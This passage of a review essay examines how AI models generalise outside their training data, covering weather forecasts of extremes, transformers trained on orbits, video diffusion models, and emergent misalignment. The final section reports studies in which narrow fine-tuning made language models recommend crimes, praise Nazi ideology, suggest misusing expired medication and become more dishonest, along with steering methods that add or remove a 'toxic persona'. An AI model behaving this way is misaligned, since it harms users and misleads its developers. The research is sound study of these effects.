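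The cold bias was larger for hot days. Nine days ahead, the hottest tenth of FourCastNet's forecasts was 0.91 °C too cold, while the coldest tenth was about right. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the training data contain too few examples of modern heat. The squared loss could also produce this difference if they matched the hottest forecasts with the hottest observed days. It trains the model to forecast an average of possible outcomes, which varies less than the weather, so the highest forecasts are too low and the lowest too high. A uniform shift of −0.45 °C combined with a narrowing of 0.45 °C at each end would give errors of −0.90 °C and zero, almost exactly the errors they found. The overall shift is therefore firmer evidence of a training-data effect than the extra error on hot days.

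The third model in their study, ACE2, shows that such a pull can occur without a new climate. ACE2 simulates the climate over decades and receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. It was trained on data from 1940–1995 and most of 2011–2022, then tested on 1996–2010, the years in between. Its simulation was still 0.35 °C too cold. This looks more like an effect of uneven training data, with many more examples from the cooler decades, than a failure to extrapolate.

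### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

The best test of extrapolation in weather forecasting changes only the network's training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979–2015. They trained one version on all the data, one with tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 (the strongest on the five-point scale) removed worldwide, and others with these cyclones removed only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested every version on category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023.

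The versions were about equally accurate for global weather as a whole, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately, even though its training data included weaker ones. Choosing storms because they reached category 5 and training with a loss that favours averages can both produce errors, but they apply equally to every version, so the differences between versions must come from the missing training examples.

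Versions trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin forecast that basin's strong cyclones better than the version trained without any. The network could evidently apply what it had learned about strong storms in one region to another. A storm that is unprecedented in its region can therefore still resemble storms from elsewhere in a global model's training data. Strong storms are much further outside the training data when they have been removed worldwide.

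Dubai's rainfall in April 2024 was about twice the highest in the region's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined forecasts of it by GraphCast, FuXi and AIFS, the European Centre's AI model. GraphCast and AIFS forecast the rainfall up to eight days ahead, according to a review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). Sun and colleagues use "translocation" to mean drawing on similar events from other regions, as opposed to extrapolating from weaker events.

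The Dubai case is a single storm, and nobody removed similar storms from the training data to check that the forecasts depended on them. But it fits the cyclone experiment well, and the forecasts would have been impossible if the models could not exceed the local maximum in their training data. The cyclone experiment is also limited because it used one fairly early model that gives a single forecast. Newer models might learn more from weak cyclones.

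### Good tracks and weak winds

Recent evaluations of cyclone forecasts cannot isolate extrapolation in the same way, because the models were trained on many strong storms. But they show that a forecast can be right about one aspect of an extreme event and consistently wrong about another. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. For the 2025 season, it compared the operational version of GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based ensemble. FGN gave a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble to the storm's actual positions for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to compare, and GenCast did so for 78%.

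Both AI models nevertheless tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. One possible reason is that strong cyclones were too weak in the AI models' training data. Both models were trained on ERA5, which underestimates the winds in cyclones, before being fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, which has stronger winds. Their forecast winds and pressures remained close to those in ERA5. The selection of storms alone can't explain the difference, because it was the same for all three, and a lack of strong cyclones in the training data can't easily explain it either.

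The models reproduced the relation between wind and pressure much better. In real storms, lower central pressure goes with stronger wind. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in HRES-fc0. So the storms were too weak but otherwise fairly realistic, which suggests that better intensity data could correct much of the error.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. The paper describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a global model trained on atmospheric data and a database of cyclones. The model forecasts intensity better than specialised regional models do, and its track forecasts are as good as those the best global models make more than a day later. Its input data are coarser than those of the physics-based models, so good intensity forecasts don't require a fine grid. But the developers changed more than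 the cyclone data, so the result doesn't measure how much the database contributed.

### Dividing up the underestimate

No study has measured how much of the error in a single set of forecasts comes from selection, from the training loss and from extrapolation. The evidence supports only a rough division, which differs between heat, wind and cyclones.

For heat, selection and the squared loss can explain the two patterns that suggested a cap. Selection makes the shortfall grow with the margin, and the squared loss trains models to forecast averages, so they predict too few records. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tested whether the AI forecasts still contain the information needed to predict records. For each location, they converted single forecasts into probabilities based on what had happened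 after similar forecasts, assuming only that higher forecasts mean higher temperatures. If 38 °C forecasts often precede 40 °C days, the probabilities reflect this.

After this correction, GraphCast scored better than HRES for every variable, kind of record and lead time that Biegert and colleagues considered. A hard cap would have given many different extremes the same forecast, and a correction of this kind could not have separated them. The underestimate is therefore largely systematic, in the sense that one can learn it from past forecasts and correct it. The scores are somewhat too favourable to every model, because the correction was fitted to the same year it was tested on. When Biegert and colleagues fitted it to 2018–2019 and applied it to 2020, for HRES and Pangu-Weather, the ranking mostly held for the hottest and coldest 1% of values, but using a different year generally reduced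 accuracy more at more extreme thresholds.

In a related study of the records of 2022, all models started from the same data and were measured against the same reference. HRES was again better on observed records, but with the corrected forecasts it was best only at short lead times. The study attributes the changes in ranking mainly to forecasts that were too moderate or too extreme, not to differences in how well the models distinguished records from ordinary days.

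Running the same model many times does not fully correct the effect of the loss, because each forecast still comes from a network trained to smooth over uncertainty. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made ensembles of 50 forecasts by slightly changing the starting conditions of three AI models that give single forecasts. This reduced the gap to ensembles designed to give probabilities but did not close it.

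The remaining effect for heat is the pull towards an older climate, which averages a few tenths of a degree. This is small compared with the AI models' typical error of 1.4 °C when forecasting heat records two days ahead, though the two figures come from different seasons and years. The models may also make some extrapolation error on the most extreme records, but there are too few of these to tell.

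The causes of the wind errors are harder to separate. HRES's smaller errors on observed records don't depend on the reference, and selecting record events would affect an ideal single simulation as much as an ideal average. The remaining shortfall could come from smoothing caused by the loss function, weak winds in ERA5 or extrapolation, and the available comparisons don't show how much each contributes.

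Direct evidence of a failure to extrapolate exists only for the strongest cyclones, and the failure appeared when the training data contained no comparable storm anywhere in the world. The same experiment could be done for heat by removing the hottest events worldwide from the training data, retraining the model with the same loss, and testing the original and retrained models on the same days. Any difference between them could then come only from the missing examples.

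## Transformers trained on planetary orbits and videos of moving objects

Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that describes planetary orbits very well, so researchers can ask whether a network trained on orbits has learned the law or only the paths. The difference matters outside the training data, because the law also applies to situations unlike any of the training orbits.

### Accurate orbits and false forces

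Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They represented each system as a sequence of positions at regular intervals and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position (R² > 0.9999). For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 1/6,000 that of a forecast that every planet stays where it is.

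The size of the gravitational force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to output this force instead of the next position. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and collected its predictions for other systems. A symbolic regression, which is a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, gave these results for five samples of the predictions:

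| Sample | Predicted force is proportional to |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. The second is nearly constant, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. For each new point, it looked up the two most similar training points and used their forces. The same formula search then returned Newton's law for all five samples, so the training examples were sufficient and the search works when there is a law to find. Vafa and colleagues had also chosen the test points most similar to the fine-tuning examples, so the transformer was mainly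 facing a new task, predicting forces, rather than unfamiliar inputs.

They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. The table is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because the samples were drawn at random from the same test set and the network computes a single function. If no short formula fits this function well, the search may return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample. The results do show that the predicted forces don't follow Newton's law. But a user can't correct the predictions with these formulas, because the formula found for one sample doesn't apply to the next.

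### The inductive bias probe

The force is only one quantity, and the transformer might have done better on another. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines what inputs a network treats alike when it learns something new from a few examples. It has four steps:

1. Choose the state that should determine the answer, such as the masses, positions and velocities in a solar system.
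2. Make up many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the trained network on each dataset.
4. Compare each copy's predictions for pairs of other inputs. Two inputs in the same state should always get the same prediction, while two inputs in different states should often get different ones.

If m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, the two scores for yes-or-no outputs are

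same-state score = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] for x and x′ in the same state

different-state score = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] for x and x′ in different states

where the probability P is over datasets and pairs of inputs.

Take a counter on a track with two positions. It starts at position 1, and the network reads a list of moves. The state is the counter's final position. Each made-up dataset assigns an output u to position 1 and an output v to position 2, both chosen at random from 0 and 1. The fine-tuning examples are "stay", with output u, and "right, stay", with output v. A network that tracks the position and a network that merely counts the moves both fit these examples perfectly, but they disagree about the other two inputs:

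| Moves | Position | Tracks the position | Counts the moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stay | 1 | u | u |
| right, left | 1 | u | v |
| right, stay | 2 | v | v |
| right | 2 | v | u |

In half of the datasets, u and v are equal. The first network always gives the same output for the same position, so its same-state score is 1. The second does so only when u equals v, so it scores 0.5. For different positions, the first network's outputs differ half the time, as often as the true outputs do, so its different-state score is 0.5. The second network's score is 0.25, because its outputs never differ for two of the four pairs. The probe needs both scores because a network that gave the same output for every input would have a perfect same-state score but a different-state score of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

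The state of an orbit consists of continuous numbers, so the similarity between two orbits is a matter of degree. For each pair of orbits, Vafa and colleagues measured how much the transformer's predictions differed and compared this with the difference between the predictions of a simple model given the true state. Across 100 small datasets, the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

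The pattern was clearer with the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. But when the probe used made-up outputs that depended on the board, the transformer scored 0.70 for identical boards and 0.62 for different ones, no better than an untrained transformer (0.71 and 0.84). It confused two different boards more often if the same moves were legal on both, with a different-state score of 0.46 compared with 0.63 for other pairs. Predicting a legal move doesn't require telling such boards apart, so the training task can explain what the representation leaves out. Training still helped the transformer predict which player had more pieces on the board. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one.

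### Coordinates as unrelated tokens

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to the way the transformer received the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, like a word in a vocabulary. Every token starts as a random list of 768 numbers, so the tokens for 1.00 and 1.02 AU are at first no more alike than those for 1 and 40 AU. The network has to learn from the data which intervals are neighbours.

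To test how well the model had learned this, Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the 768-dimensional space along which the tokens lie in the order of their coordinates. The best direction for each axis gave an R² of about 0.86. That leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to a typical error of 37% of the coordinate's standard deviation. If every interval counts equally, this is about 11 AU, twice Jupiter's distance from the Sun. Points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

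In a smaller experiment with sine waves, the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of intervals V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

Keeping the map equally good with twice as many intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. With 7,000 intervals, the gains from more data slowed, whereas cutting the number to 128 greatly improved the map.

Liu and colleagues may go too far in arguing that a network without an accurate map cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone forces. Each interval has its own token, so only rounding loses information, and the network predicts orbits very accurately from these tokens. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network could store positions in a form that a straight-line fit misses. But a distorted map should at least make the force harder to learn from a few examples.

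### Ellipses and forces

An alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Vafa and colleagues had found that tokens worked better. When Liu and colleagues tried numbers, small errors built up as the network fed its predictions back in, and planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, numbers gave better predictions than tokens for every size of training set.

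They then varied the network's context length (how many earlier positions it could use) and tested which physical quantities a linear fit could recover from its internal numbers.

| Positions in context | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force. They call the second network Newtonian. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results.

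A short calculation explains why two positions favour the force. If the time step Δt is small,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a · Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network only has to work out the last one. In these simulations, the acceleration is 1/r² and Δt is 0.2, which makes the correction 0.04 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 2. A network with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue it. That is less sensitive to noise, and its long-range predictions were in fact more accurate.

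This comes close to testing whether representation is a cause, which requires keeping the examples fixed and changing only their description, but Liu and colleagues also changed the loss, added noise and used simpler orbits. With coordinates given as numbers and a long context, the network learned ellipses instead of the force, so the tokens can't be the only reason the force was missing. Shortening the context changes the architecture and the information available to the network, as well as the representation.

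Every star in the simpler orbits has the same mass, but in the data of Vafa and colleagues the mass varies and the network has to infer it from the motion. At distance 1, the correction would be 0.04 for a star of mass 1 and 0.16 for a star of mass 4, and two positions aren't enough to determine the mass. A network with a context of two positions would therefore fail on those data, and would need at least three.

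Liu and colleagues also looked for the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output the force. A cleaner experiment would repeat the original training and fine-tuning with numbers in place of tokens, then check whether the formula search returns Newton's law. It would also help to test both new networks on a planet pushed off its ellipse, for example by a passing star. For a lone planet, the ellipse is exactly right, so ordinary orbits can't show which network extrapolates better. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian one would.

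### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) point out that a wrong force after fine-tuning does not prove that the original network contained a wrong force, because fine-tuning changes the weights. To support this objection, they replicated the orbit experiment and tried several ways of obtaining the force on 50 test sets outside the training distribution.

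| Method | Correlation with the true force | Mean percentage error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear fit to the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear fit to the unchanged network's internal numbers | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

A formula search on the second method's predictions found a term proportional to 1/r² plus a remainder, so the method recovered Newton's law only partially. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The network could lower its loss on these data without using the planet's speed and distance, and after fine-tuning, its activations encoded both less well.

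Vafa and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but their original paper answers part of the objection. The five false formulas came from the larger test, whose fine-tuning data included about 9,000 systems with varied star masses, so a single star mass can't explain them. They also argue that many quantities may be readable from a network's internal numbers without revealing which ones the network uses. The high correlation in the table has this weakness. The gap between 0.45 and 0.91 indicates that the network performs much of the force calculation, but not that it relies on the result when it learns a new task.

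Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulated supernovae, which the networks predicted badly. Linear fits to the unchanged networks recovered almost nothing about the energy of the gas, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the correlation to 0.71, so most of this skill must have come from the fine-tuning used to test it. Examining the unchanged network is therefore the right way to find out what it learned from the orbits. But a user who fine-tunes it gets the errors that Vafa and colleagues measured, whatever the network contained before.

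### Balls that imitate the training videos

A video model has to work out positions and speeds from pixels. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Bingyi Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains. The training videos were simulations of a ball that moved at constant speed, collided with another ball or fell in an arc. These scenes were simple enough for a program to measure the speed of each ball in the generated videos. The models received the first three of 32 frames, enough to determine the speed, and generated the rest. The balls in the training videos had speeds from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.4, in the simulator's units.

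For balls at constant speed within these ranges, the best combination of model and data had a mean speed error of 0.012, barely above the measurement error of 0.010. Outside the ranges, the same model's error was 0.427. Larger models and more videos steadily reduced the error inside the ranges but not outside them. One medium-sized model's error outside the ranges was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

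When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on speeds of 1–1.25 and 3.75–4 and then showed it balls at speeds in between, the generated balls sped up or slowed down towards one of the two training ranges. If they move towards the nearer range, a ball at speed 3 comes out too fast and a ball at speed 2 too slow. These speeds lie inside the convex hull of the training speeds, so the hull again fails to predict the error. When the gap was narrower, the model got most of the speeds right. The hull predicted the errors better for collisions, where leaving out blocks of speeds from the middle of the training range increased the errors only a little, but errors were large outside the range.

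In another test, the training balls moved to the right at speeds of 2.5–4, and the models made slower test balls move too fast. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the training videos, a slow ball moving to the right sometimes turned around after the third frame. They conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule, and suggest that a mirrored video was the closest match. But a ball moving right at speed 1 differs in velocity by 1.5 from the slowest training ball moving right and by 3.5 from the slowest one moving left. "Closest" must therefore refer to something other than velocity, probably similarity in the learned representation. This makes the explanation less useful for predicting errors, unless one can measure that similarity.

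Kang and colleagues tested how a model handles conflicting attributes. They trained it on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. Right after the given frames, the ball turned into a blue square. Red squares likewise turned into balls in all 1,400 tests, so colour takes priority over shape. Comparing the other attributes in pairs gave the order colour, size, velocity, shape, from highest to lowest priority. A model trained only on slow red balls and fast blue balls should therefore keep a fast red ball red and slow it down.

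A rule based on shape fits the training data as well as one based on colour does, so the order must come from the model's inductive bias. Shape may rank last because a circle fills 79% of the square around it, so turning one into the other changes few pixels.

More varied training data helped with new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene showed four of eight kinds of object falling and hitting each other. People judged 67% of the model's videos of new combinations physically implausible after it trained on 6 combinations, 18% after 30, and 10% after 60.

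### Motion rules built into the model

*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art video models frequently break physical laws. As with the orbits, a wrong output doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, passed videos of physically possible and impossible events through three general video models. A linear fit to the best model's internal numbers distinguished the two kinds with 81% accuracy. The same kind of fit to the compressed video that the models take as input did no better than chance, so the models must compute the difference. This doesn't show how much they use that information when generating a video.

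One remedy is to correct the output during generation. *Least-Action-Guided Diffusion for Physical Extrapolation* (2026) first generates a sample for familiar conditions. It then uses the principle of least action, from which the laws of motion follow, to keep the result physically consistent under new conditions. The user must already know the physics of the system.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, instead built general rules of motion into the model. Their network describes each frame by the positions and sizes of the things in it, calculates velocity and acceleration from the first three frames, and then repeats three steps:

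- new acceleration = old acceleration + learned correction
- new velocity = old velocity + acceleration
- new position = old position + velocity

They tested it on five tasks made with Kang and colleagues' simulator. The table gives the average position error for models trained on one task at a time.

| Model | Inside the training range | Outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard video diffusion model | 0.069 | 0.369 |
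| New model without the motion rules | 0.104 | 0.273 |
| New model with ordinary image features instead of positions and sizes | 0.062 | 0.151 |
| Full new model | 0.044 | 0.057 |

Both changes were necessary, and the motion rules mattered more. The full model, trained only on red balls moving right, predicted the motion of a blue square moving left.

Some of this success comes directly from the design. Even with a learned correction of zero, the rules produce motion at constant speed, a fall in an arc and steady growth or shrinkage, which are three of the five tasks. The sine features in the curve-fitting experiment also had the answer built in. Collisions and bounces are a better test because the velocity changes abruptly and the network has to learn when. Outside the training range, the new model's error was 0.078 for collisions, compared with 0.191 for the standard model, and 0.075 for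 bounces, compared with 0.243. Li and colleagues trained each model only once, so these figures don't show how much the errors would vary between training runs.

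## Language models fine-tuned on a narrow task and asked about other things

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its answers on subjects that are not in the new data. In February 2025, researchers reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes recommended crimes or praised Nazi ideology when asked about other things. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" describes behaviour that is harmful and contrary to what the developers intended. The journal version is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

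### The insecure code experiment

The training set contained 6,000 programming requests that did not mention security. Each answer consisted only of code with a security hole, without a comment or warning. For example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer change the copy.

After fine-tuning on this set, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming tasks. Betley and colleagues then gave it eight open-ended prompts, such as "hey I feel bored" and a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers to each prompt, and a second language model scored the answers for harm and coherence. About 20% were misaligned. For example, one reply to "hey I feel bored" suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired medication that could make the user woozy. The original GPT-4o never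 gave a misaligned answer.

The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, lower for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and close to zero for the weakest models. Requiring an answer inside a Python template raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had shown no effect without it.

Betley and colleagues ran several controls to find out which feature of the data mattered.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
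| --- | --- |
| Insecure code without comment | Yes |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, explicitly requested by the user, for example for teaching | No similar effect |
| Compliance with harmful requests | No similar effect |
| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil | Yes, most often when the question resembled the training format |
| Number sequences written by an ordinary model | Almost none |

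In the most informative control, the user asks for insecure code. The answers are the same as in the main experiment, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the effect depends on the intent that the answers imply.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up from 2025, instead describes the effect as an erosion of safety training. This can't be the whole explanation. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while the models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. The effect also appeared in a model without safety training, although that model responded to everything with code, which made its answers hard to classify. In a cleaner test, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained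 to answer every request, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

### Why one character could affect many topics

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code could teach it to write insecure code when asked for code, or to answer every question as a malicious person would. Both behaviors lower the loss on the training examples, which contain only requests for code, so the model's inductive bias determines which behavior it learns.

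The leading explanation is that the model already has a representation of a malicious character before fine-tuning. Its earlier training text includes the words of villains, doctors and teenagers, and representing what sort of person is speaking helps it predict what they will say on any subject. If fine-tuning strengthens the representation of a villain because this helps predict insecure code, the model's answers about medicine or marriage change too.

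Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe fine-tuning as evidence about which character is answering. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how this might work:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) · P(character)

Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 99% to a helpful assistant and 1% to a malicious one. The helpful assistant would put an undisclosed security hole in its code 1% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability of the malicious assistant is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0099), or about 45%, and after two it is over 98%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both would have written it and the probability would have stayed at 1%.

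These numbers are only illustrative, and taken literally, the calculation overestimates malicious behavior. It implies that after 6,000 examples the assistant is almost certainly malicious, yet GPT-4o gave normal answers 80% of the time. One possible reason is that a careless programmer also writes insecure code but gives ordinary answers about boredom, and the training data do little to distinguish carelessness from malice.

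*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found a related effect without fine-tuning, and the effect depended on who appeared to have written the harmful text. The prompt contained eight examples of harmful advice, with the same text presented either as the model's own earlier answers or as documents. With risky financial advice, 32.4% of the scored answers to other questions were misaligned when the examples appeared as the model's answers, compared with 0.7% when they appeared as documents. With dangerous sports advice, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%.

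### Adding and removing a direction

Inside the model, a piece of text is a long list of numbers h, called its activations. If a character corresponds to a direction v of length 1 in the space of these numbers, researchers can strengthen the character by adding a multiple of v, which is called steering, or remove it by subtracting the part of h that lies along v:

steering: h′ = h + αv

removal: h′ = h − (h · v)v

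With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and removal gives (0, 4). If the direction causes misalignment, adding it should make a normal model misaligned, and removing it should make a misaligned model normal.

Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, looked for such directions in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large collection, here 2.1 million, each with its own direction. They proceeded in four steps:

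1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and on insecure code.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned answers, while limiting incoherent answers to 10%.
4. They looked up which texts activated these ten features most.

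The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models in the main experiment from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

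The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when it was rewarded for wrong answers instead of being shown examples of them. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and cannot describe a character, so this is good evidence that the character was already in the model before this training.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used a simpler method, comparing a model's activations when its system prompt told it to be evil with those when the prompt told it to be kind. They called the difference a persona vector. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Chen's team found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such vectors. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting the vectors, during training or afterwards, changes how much misalignment appears. But *VSPO* (2026) warns that the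 effects of such steering depend heavily on the layer and strength chosen, and that one vector can affect several traits.

Also in 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues subtracted a misaligned model's average activations during normal answers from those during misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from models fine-tuned on other data made them more aligned. Directions from separate fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

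*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the feature search in four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. A search of a million web documents for text related to these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the character comes from the original training text, though only retraining without those stories could confirm it.

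In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce the direction. They fine-tuned one small model separately on three kinds of bad advice and ranked the attention heads, the units that pass information between words, in each resulting model. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

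| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads restored | With random heads restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, although the test used only nine questions. The overlap between the three models is less surprising than it looks, because Haseeb and Tahir calculated all three directions from the same answers, which the medical model had written.

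### Evidence against a single direction

Li and colleagues point out that the shared direction was calculated mostly from one type of data, in which a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer. They also calculated the directions for other types of data.

| Data for the two fine-tunes | Cosine similarity of the directions |
| --- | --- |
| Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
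| Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the misalignment direction found in that model lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. If misalignment in general had a single direction, both removals would have lowered the rate.

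Li and colleagues also found that the misalignment depends on how close a question is to the fine-tuning data. They measured this distance in the original model's representation and compared it with how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation was −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation for individual questions is probably weaker, because they first averaged groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise. For the three advice datasets, the closest questions were also the most open-ended, which leave more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code dataset did not have this confound.

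When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They take their findings as evidence against an evil persona, because models instructed to be evil showed no consistent relation between distance and harm. The findings rule out a complete and permanent change of character, but a character that appears more readily in contexts like the training data would produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues had also already found several features rather than one. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more false statements, while a feature for sarcasm did lead to false statements.

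*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can behave very differently. It also found that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a stricter definition than Betley and colleagues and did not count a wish for more power as misaligned.

The effect replicates well, but the evidence on how to reverse it is mixed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on secure code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1% within 35 small training steps. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found a similarly steep fall with just 40 safe examples of financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the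 rapid recovery largely disappeared. The same check on secure code and health advice would show whether those recoveries also depend on length.

Most of the training data in these studies were written by language models. When Wang and colleagues used wrong answers written by people, misalignment appeared only in models that had also become somewhat incoherent or had been slightly misaligned from the start. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a released product, more dishonest, which suggests that the problem is not confined to artificial data.

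### Old bird names and other odd cases

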